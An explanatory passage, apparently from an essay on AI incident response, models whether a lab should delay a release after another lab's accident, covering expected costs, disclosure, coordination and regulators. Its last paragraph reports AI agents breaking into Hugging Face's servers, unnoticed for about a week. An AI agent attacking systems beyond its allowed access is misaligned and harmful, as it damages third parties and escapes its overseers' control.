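B doesn't yet know what went wrong at A. It puts the chance that its own model has the same fault at 20%. If the model does have the fault, B expects a 25% chance of a similar accident during the month, which would cost it $3 billion in lost business and settlements. The expected cost of releasing is 0.20 × 0.25 × $3 billion, or $150 million. That is less than the cost of waiting, so B releases the model if it cares only about money.

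| What changes | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of releasing | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 million | $150 million | Release |
| A's report raises the chance of a shared fault to 80% | $200 million | $600 million | Wait |
| A's report lowers the chance to 2% | $200 million | $15 million | Release |
| C waits too, so B loses fewer customers | $50 million | $150 million | Wait |
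| B would have to pay for all the harm, $20 billion | $200 million | $1 billion | Wait |

A detailed report from A is especially valuable because it can help B decide correctly whether to delay its model. A general scare would only make B more nervous, and might delay a safe model as easily as a dangerous one. But A also has the most to fear from lawsuits, so its lawyers may withhold the details B needs by Friday.

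Whether B waits depends as much on C's behaviour as on the accident. B might wait if it could be sure that C would too, but promising each other to wait would carry some legal risk, even if the delay were short. A regulator could order both to wait while it investigated the accident, and neither would then lose customers to the other.

B also has to hear about the accident in time. A hospital would notice at once that its computers had stopped, but OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A competitor launching a model with the same fault on 15 July would have had no warning, and one launching on the 17th would have known only that an agent had attacked someone's servers.
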